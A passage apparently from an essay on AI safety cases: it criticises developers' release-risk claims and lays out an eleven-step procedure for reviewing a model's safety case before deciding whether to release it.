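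Cotra's proposal would help develop those methods, but developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Besides evidence, they need an explicit argument that connects it to the decision whether to release, even if that argument supports only moderate confidence.

Greenblatt's prediction has held so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without publishing any estimate of the remaining risk, and Anthropic describes its risks in words such as "low". The companies' safety arguments are useful, and outsiders can criticise them, but neither company should claim that they provide the kind of assurance people expect of a nuclear plant.

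### A review procedure

1. State the decision, the exact version of the model, who will use it and through which products.
2. List every route to serious harm. Write a separate claim for each, with the level of risk that the developer will accept.
3. For each claim, mark which arguments would be enough alone and which are necessary steps. Multiply doubts only for the first kind, and only as far as the arguments are independent.
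4. Write down what the arguments share, including the threat model, the test questions, the staff and the software settings. Investigate the most doubtful shared assumption first.
5. Ask people who did not write the case to list defeaters. Record how serious each would be for its own argument and for the whole case.
6. Check the date and the model version behind every piece of evidence. Set aside results from other versions unless someone has argued that they still apply.
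7. Estimate the overall doubt twice, with favourable and unfavourable assumptions. If the decision changes, treat the case as unproven.
8. Set the events and the date that will end the case. Name the person who watches for each event, and decide what happens to access if nobody renews the case in time.
9. Record what outside reviewers saw, who paid them, and whether the company could edit or block their findings. List the subjects of any redactions.
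10. Have the person who will decide explain the case unaided. If the decision depends on something they can't explain, they should name whose judgement they are trusting and why.
11. Approve the release, approve a narrower one or refuse it. Publish the reasons along with any dissent.
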